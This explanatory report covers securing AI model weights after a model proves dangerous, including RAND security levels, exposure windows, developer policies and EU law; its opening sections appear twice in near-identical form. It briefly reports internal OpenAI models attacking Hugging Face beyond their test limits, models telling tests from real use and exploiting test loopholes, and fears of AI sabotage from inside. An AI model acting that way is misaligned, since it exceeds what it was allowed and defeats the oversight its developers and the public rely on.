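# Securing AI Model Weights After a Model Proves Dangerous: Deadlines, Presumed Exposure, Log Audits and the Value of a Late Upgrade

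## How does a dangerous model end up under ordinary security?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, software adjusts billions of these numbers until the model performs well on enormous amounts of text and other data. The finished weights can be stored in a very large file, and anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

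A developer decides how securely to store a closed model's weights when it first saves them, but often learns what the model can do only later, through testing or use. If tests then show that the model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the weights are already stored under security meant for an ordinary model. The law then has to settle how quickly the developer must secure them, whether to treat them as already exposed, what the developer must look for in its access records, and what a late upgrade is worth if someone may already have a copy.

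### What a thief gets

Much later work in this area builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights and the computing power to run them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and possibly recoverable from them.

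Developers limit the misuse of a model in two ways, and neither holds once someone else has the weights. The first is to put safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, staff who watch for suspicious use, and the power to close an account. These work only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, and Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

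Other safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusals of certain requests, and further training can remove them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, listed this among the main harms of theft. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance intact. Most of the evidence here comes from models that developers released deliberately, but a stolen file works in the same way as a published one.

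A developer cannot take back stolen weights or switch off the thief's copy, which keeps working even if the developer changes its passwords, withdraws the product or releases a safer version. A thief who agrees to delete the file may already have made another copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, notes that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, so that people who could never have broken into the developer's systems end up with the model.

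### The five security levels

The protection a model needs depends on which attackers the developer wants to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system reaches a level if it would probably stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who that includes |
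|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups that spend only moderate effort on the target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
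| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good commercial practice, such as encryption, prompt software updates, strong logins and logs of access to the weights. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer at SL2 may stop an outsider who probes its network but remain vulnerable to an engineer with a valid login, or to a hacker who has taken over that engineer's laptop.

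From SL3 upward, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The benchmark includes two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them to serve users. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for it.

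A security level applies to the whole system, so it can be no higher than the level of the least protected copy of the weights. RAND gives the example of a developer with otherwise comprehensive security who keeps an extra, less secure copy, which a thief could steal instead. Thiergart remarked in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

The scale is also less precise than its numbering suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A law that simply required SL3 would specify only an outcome, and somebody would still have to judge whether a given data centre would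 probably stop a crime syndicate.

### Where the leading developers stand

No developer's security level is public, so the available figures are estimates by people close to the field. Thiergart co-leads a task force of around 40 people that wants American laboratories to be able to deploy SL5. In May 2025 she gave her own estimate that most of the leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, while a few very advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some were much lower.

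Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety claims of AI companies, was less generous that August. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 entirely credible. Anthropic went further and claimed strong protection against most attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the list from the company's policy, which included organised criminals, terrorists, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. But Anthropic's standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought that this exclusion probably covered many employees, and that it also weakened protection against outside attackers, because many of them can hack an insider.

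*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, gives a newer and higher estimate, putting the leading companies at broadly SL3, which still leaves them vulnerable to states. It also lists a series of lapses at Anthropic that spring, including one in which an unauthorised group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group got to use the model, which is different from copying its weights. In November 2026 *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, described years of internal complaints that OpenAI's controls were lax. It also reported that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work. OpenAI replied that its main code repository does not contain model weights and that it invests heavily in security.

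Taken together, the estimates suggest a move from roughly SL2 to roughly SL3 in about a year. I would not put much weight on the SL3 estimate, since SL3 requires resistance to insiders, and that is where the public evidence looks worst. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry and government and concluded that the gap between the adoption of AI and its security was still widening, though three of its authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services.

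## How does a dangerous model end up under ordinary security?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training software adjusts billions of these numbers until the model performs well on enormous quantities of text and other data. The finished weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

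A developer chooses how securely to store a closed model's weights when it first saves them, but often learns what the model can do only later, through testing or use. If tests then show that the model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, its weights are already stored under security chosen for an ordinary model. The law then has to settle how fast the developer must secure the weights, whether to treat them as already exposed, what the developer must look for in its access records, and what a late upgrade is worth if someone may already have a copy.

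### What a thief gets

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which much later work in this area builds on, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND's estimate at the time was under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights and the computing power to run them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and might be recoverable from them.

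A developer's safeguards against misuse stop working once someone else has the model's weights. Filters that block dangerous answers, staff who watch for suspicious use, and the power to close accounts, for example, protect a model only while it runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic said that it banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude model in ways that could support biological weapons work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

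Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove these refusals. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, listed this among the main harms of theft. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn, in joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance intact. Much of the evidence here comes from models that developers released on purpose, but a stolen file works the same way.

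A developer cannot take back stolen weights or switch them off, because the thief has a copy that the developer has no connection to. The copy keeps working even if the developer changes its passwords, withdraws the product or releases a safer version. A thief who agrees to delete the file may already have made another copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Stein-Perlman (2025) notes, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, so that people who could never have broken into the developer end up with the model.

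### The five security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system reaches a level if it would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who that includes |
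|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups that spend only moderate effort on the target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
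| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good commercial practice, such as encryption, prompt software updates, strong logins and logs of access to the weights. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer at SL2 may keep out a stranger who probes its network but still be vulnerable to an engineer with a valid login, or to a hacker who has taken over that engineer's laptop.

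From SL3 upward, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them for production use. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

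A security level applies to the whole system, so the least protected copy of the weights limits the level a developer can reach. RAND gives the example of a developer with otherwise comprehensive security who keeps an extra, less secure copy, which a thief could take instead. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

RAND's scale is also less precise than its numbering suggests. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A law that simply required "SL3" would specify only a result, so somebody would still have to judge whether a given data centre would probably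 stop a crime syndicate.

### Where the leading developers stand

Most of the available figures are estimates by people close to the field. Thiergart co-leads a task force of around 40 people that wants American laboratories to be able to deploy SL5. In May 2025 she estimated that most of the leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She noted that nobody states such things publicly.

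Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety claims of AI companies, was less generous that August. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 entirely credible. Anthropic claimed more than SL2, saying it had strong protection against most attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the list from the company's policy, which includes organised criminals, terrorists, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. But Anthropic's standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this exclusion probably covered many employees and also mattered for outside attacks, because many outside attackers can hack an insider.

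*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives a newer and higher estimate, putting the leading companies at broadly SL3, which still leaves them vulnerable to attacks by states. It also lists a series of lapses at Anthropic that spring, including one in which an unauthorised group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, though reaching a model is different from copying its weights. In the autumn, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, described a long history of internal complaints that OpenAI's controls were lax. One source said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August. OpenAI replied that its main code repository does not contain model weights and that it invests heavily in security.

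Together, the estimates suggest a move from roughly SL2 to roughly SL3 in about a year. The SL3 estimate deserves less trust than the SL2 one, because SL3 requires resistance to insiders and that is where the public evidence looks worst. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research and describe a widening gap between AI adoption and AI security, though they disclose that three of them work for a company that sells AI security services.

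### Why the danger comes to light late

A cautious developer could store every model at SL4 from the first day, but strong security slows research. Among RAND's experts, the most disputed SL4 and SL5 measures were those likely to reduce productivity and collaboration. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Developers tend to tie stronger protection to evidence of danger. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, under most of these policies developers compare the thresholds with the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The model stays under ordinary security until a test result triggers stronger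 protection.

This order of events causes a delay, because evaluators need a trained model to test, and by then its weights already exist as a file. RAND lists five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installations run by a separate organisation. The weights may have reached several of these settings before the evaluators finish.

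The first round of tests may also underestimate what a model can do, because the same weights perform differently depending on how people use them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe large gains from letting a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, without changing the weights. Better instructions, or tools that let the model run its own code, can have a similar effect. Thiergart mentions in a talk that someone used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which people in the field had considered a fairly high bar for a model.

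Further training can also change how dangerous a model is. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 for additional cyber capabilities, and developers sometimes deliberately train a version on dangerous material to learn how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some versions for internal use may never be evaluated. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

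The moment of discovery is partly a matter of judgement. Developers more often find that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as several did in 2025, than that a model clearly has one. Stein-Perlman observes that until the spring of that year AI companies said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that within about three months four of them said their strongest models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. He thinks the companies' own test reports did not support their earlier denials for the previous generation of models. If he is right, some models may have crossed a threshold well before anyone announced it. Because developers run the tests and interpret the results themselves, they also have some control over when any legal duty triggered by discovery begins.

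A striking recent surprise came on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack while under test. OpenAI almost certainly knew that the models had some hacking ability. But the test was presumably not meant to involve breaking into an outside company, and the models could evidently do more than the people who set its limits had allowed for.

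The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes the idea that capabilities arrive in sudden jumps. It points to SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test on which the best scores were about 60% at the start of 2025. Researchers forecast 87% for early 2026, when the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. This is decent evidence that a developer can foresee roughly how good its next model will be at programming, but weaker evidence that it can foresee when a model will cross a dangerous threshold. An average over many tasks can climb steadily, while the ability to complete a whole attack appears only when the model can do the last missing step. The argument also weakens the industry's position a little, because a developer that can forecast a dangerous capability can raise its security before training ends and has less excuse for still being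 at SL2 when the model proves dangerous.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when the developer first stores the weights until they reach the required protection level, meaning the security that a law or policy demands for a model with that capability. Let *s* be the month of first storage, *d* the month in which the developer discovers the danger, and *p* the month in which the last copy reaches the required level. Then

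window = *p* − *s* = (*d* − *s*) + (*p* − *d*).

The first term is the time before discovery, when the developer has no particular reason to hurry. Earlier and better testing shortens it, but a deadline for hardening (raising the security around weights already stored or in use) does not. The second term is the time between discovery and full protection. A deadline can shorten it, but only as far as engineering allows, and RAND expects some of the work for the highest security levels to take years.

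If security stays the same, a month before the danger is discovered adds as much to the risk of theft as a month after, because the weights are the same. If better prompting reveals a dangerous ability in month 3, a copy stolen in month 1 has that ability too. The case is less clear if the ability came from further training. A thief with the earlier version would have to repeat that training, which may be cheap or may depend on data the thief doesn't have. In either case, longer exposure raises the risk because attackers can try again. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is higher.

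In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training Model M and stores its weights at several sites under SL2. Three months later, evaluators find a dangerous capability that crosses a threshold, which raises the required protection level to SL3. The developer starts hardening its sites and brings the last one up to SL3 in month 9.

| Month | Event | Security of the weights | Exposure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
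| 0 | The developer stores the weights at several sites | SL2 | 0 months |
| 3 | Evaluators find the dangerous capability | SL2 | 3 months |
| 9 | The last site reaches SL3 | SL3 | 9 months |

The figures for Model M are illustrative and don't describe any real developer. The six months of hardening is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The window for Model M is nine months, three before discovery and six after it. If the evaluators had found the capability in month 1 and hardening had still taken six months, the window would have been seven months. If they had found it in month 3 and the developer had hardened its sites in half the time, it would have been six. Storing the weights at SL3 from month 0 would have left no window, but the developer would have had to guard every untested model as if it were dangerous. Even then, the weights would have been safe only from the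 attackers that SL3 should stop. The upgrade in month 9 makes much less difference against an intelligence agency determined to steal Model M.

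## What have developers promised to do when a model needs stronger protection?

In month 3 the developer of Model M knows that the model is dangerous, but its weights are still under SL2. Several companies have published voluntary policies that say what they would do in this situation. METR compared twelve such policies in December 2025. Eleven include measures to protect weights, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Much of what they say concerns models that a developer has yet to finish or sell. Anthropic's policy was the most complete on weights that already exist, but the company has since dropped the strictest part of what it said about them.

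### Anthropic's promise to delete

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a separate scale from RAND's. The default, ASL-2, included security designed to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from nearly all attackers without state backing. A model needed ASL-3 security once it could either significantly help someone with a basic technical education obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

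Anthropic's staff had to test a model in depth when it became notably more capable than the last one they had tested that way. A model counted as notably more capable after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Staff aimed to finish the tests within about a month. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

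If a model then needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not provide at once, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It had used the same words in version 2.0, in October 2024. The two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to set up, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised that "we will delete model weights", though it expected to need this rarely. It also promised to train no model of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place.

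If Model M's developer had moved every copy to an isolated network within two weeks of the discovery, the exposure window would have closed after three and a half months instead of nine. The developer could then have returned the weights to each site once that site reached the required level. Deleting every copy would have closed the window just as early, but the developer would have lost the results of the whole training run. Both measures depend on finding every copy, and neither affects a copy stolen in month 1.

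Under the clause, the officers who would have to order the deletion also judged whether an interim measure was good enough, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that one is. Anthropic also reserved the option to lower its own requirements if a competitor had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

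Still, the threat of losing a model is a good reason to prepare early, and Anthropic planned to. It aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That checkpoint came well before the research threshold. A developer that starts strengthening security at an early warning sign can keep the window of exposure short even if the work takes many months.

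### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Under its policy, that was enough, even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

The version history published by Anthropic (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for ASL-3 security, and many of its controls were already in place then. Under the plan, staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Their computers would run only approved software. The security team would collect logs centrally, set automatic alerts for access to the weights, and plant fake weights as traps for intruders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about seven months after publishing the plan. Because the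 new protections were ready when Opus 4 went on sale, Anthropic never publicly faced a choice between an interim measure and deletion.

Opus 4's weights must have existed for some time before that day, since staff had to test the model first. Anthropic had committed to publish summaries of its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. The public learned roughly when protection arrived (*p* in the exposure window), but Anthropic had not committed to disclose when it first saved the weights (*s*), how many sites held them, or what protected them in the meantime.

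### The insiders Anthropic left out

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the activation. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. The new text excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, whatever their skill, who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still applied to other employees. Anthropic calls the change a minor revision to a footnote in its version history.

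Critics thought the change was major. Some suspected that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing is the main evidence for this, and it falls well short of proof. But the timing does show how much freedom a company has when it writes the rule, judges its own compliance and can amend the text the week before the rule applies. The board had to approve the change, and Anthropic published it with an explanation.

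Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. For the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly changed the risk. For the research threshold, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

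The reason for the weapons threshold holds only if the thief keeps the model to himself. An employee who sells or publishes the weights gives many people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Outsiders can also take over an employee's account, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. A better defence of the company is that its October 2024 plan included measures against insiders, such as approval by a second person and simulated insider attacks. Leaving a group out of the standard meant only that Anthropic could meet the standard without showing that it could stop that group.

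The argument then moved to the companies that run data centres for Anthropic. In an online exchange, a critic worried that hundreds of people at these partners, perhaps including senior executives with a motive to take the weights, would count as sophisticated insiders. He later allowed that the number might be only in the tens. A participant from Anthropic's side replied that the standard did cover partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed that Anthropic met its standard, but said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. He added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded insider as a security incident. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how many people at the partner companies have authorised access, and that number is not public.

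### What replaced the deletion clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the deletion clause, the interim measures and the promise to act promptly. *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not restore them. The change also extends to a broader commitment. The governance research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

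Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this has not yet happened. The argument explains why a company might drop a promise to delete a valuable model. It is a weaker explanation for dropping the interim measures, because keeping weights on an isolated network for a few weeks burdens a developer far less than stopping work.

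As a result, Anthropic can protect a model less strongly than it thinks the industry should without breaking a promise. One of its thresholds covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to design novel chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the industry, but its own plan is for protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It must be open about this gap in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, which has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds and is meeting the matching standards.

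Anthropic remains firmly committed to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Since version 3.1 of its policy, the company has also said it may consider pausing in other cases.

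### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to version 2, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release and "appropriate security controls" during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

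On paper, OpenAI's framework is stricter than Anthropic's approach because it requires protection during development. But if tests show only after training that a model is High, the time when the controls should have applied has already passed, and the thresholds do not specify how OpenAI should make up for it. In 2025 the framework also described the High security standard in fairly general terms and left the Critical standard to be defined later. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announced the change and remained more protective than that competitor.

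The first test of the Critical threshold came in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls on the model. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers.

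OpenAI acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before it formally classified the model. Pausing the inadequately protected work was also much faster than hardening every system it ran on, and Anthropic's isolated network had the same advantage. But a pause protects the weights only if the copies are also removed from the weaker systems, because an idle copy is as easy to steal as one in use. A pause also provides no information about the period before 7 August, when some of the work on Astra was evidently running under controls that OpenAI no longer considered sufficient.

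### The levels Google DeepMind recommends

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce that risk. For each of these levels, the company recommends a security level on RAND's scale. Anthropic's policy now also refers to SL4, a level on that scale, so the two companies' policies can be partly compared.

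| Capability | Google DeepMind's recommendation (2025) | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with limited skill or resources to make weapons of mass destruction | SL2 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Current ASL-3 protections or better |
| Replacing scarce experts in the design of novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | At least as strong as ASL-3 |
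| Speeding up AI research substantially | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if AI doubles the rate of progress | Research into much stronger security; logs of all critical development work |
| Automating the work of whole AI research teams | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | The same |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly SL4 for models that can automate the work of whole AI research teams. They differ most over weapons. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that gives people with low to medium resources meaningful help with a weapon, while Anthropic protects such models at ASL-3. Anthropic's own argument about insiders partly supports Google DeepMind's position, because protecting the weights matters less if jailbreaks are the likelier route to misuse.

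If Model M's dangerous capability were help with a biological weapon, the model would have no exposure window under Google DeepMind's recommendation, because its weights have been under SL2 since month 0. If SL3 were required, the window would be nine months, even though the weights and the potential thieves would be the same. A law that set a deadline without fixing the security level would therefore let the developer decide whether the deadline ever applied.

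Google DeepMind also calls these levels recommendations for the industry as a whole, and has said that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic made a similar reservation in 2026. This is a rather odd condition for a security upgrade, because a company that protects its weights better than its rivals do still leaves thieves fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, unless the rivals' models are just as capable and easier to steal.

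### Dates, earlier copies and outside checks

The policies set specific times only for testing and reporting. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish its tests within about a month. Under version 3.4, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. The only time limit Anthropic ever set for securing weights that already needed ASL-3 was "promptly", and it has since removed that word.

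Anthropic's record with its own testing schedule suggests that a developer could miss or extend even a fixed deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. Its reason was sensible, since the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well. If a regulator had set the limit, Anthropic would have had to ask for the extension, though the regulator might well have granted it.

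The policies do even less about copies that a thief may have taken before the developer discovered the danger. When Anthropic tested a model under version 2.2, it left some margin in case someone stole the weights in the following months and improved them, but it made no similar allowance for a theft before the tests. The company also planned exercises for a security incident involving weights, but such exercises start from an incident that somebody has noticed.

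The Risk Reports come closer to a look-back, since Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases in which its protections departed, even temporarily, from what it had previously reported. But a developer that had kept Model M under SL2, as its last report described, would have no departure to report. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical development work, which would be more useful because investigators could search them later. However, it lists these logs among its measures for automated research, and a developer might need them sooner, for a model with a weapons capability.

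Outside checks have improved but remain narrow. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but it says this review does not cover substantive outcomes. Since version 3.0, the policy has also provided for external reviewers of the Risk Reports, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must use them when a report covers models at the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment on it publicly.

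Their task is to judge the report's reasoning, and the policy doesn't require them to inspect a data centre. The ASL-3 standard called for independent testers to attack the company's defences, but the findings went to management. OpenAI's framework similarly provided for sharing audit findings with internal stakeholders and publishing summaries. Under arrangements like these, an outsider could read that Model M's developer had a sound plan for hardening its sites but have no way to check that the last one reached SL3 in month 9.

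## What do current laws require for weights already in storage?

The European Union and several American states have turned parts of these company policies into law. The European rules cover model weights in the most detail. They require a developer to protect weights it already holds, and to protect them better if the model proves more dangerous, but they set no deadline for the improvement.

### The European duty of adequate protection

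The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, a measure of computing work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice, opens with a statement by the independent experts who led its drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

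Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has placed four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the duty, mentions accidental leaks, model theft and securing the weights. It also suggests protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", but does not specify a security level or a date.

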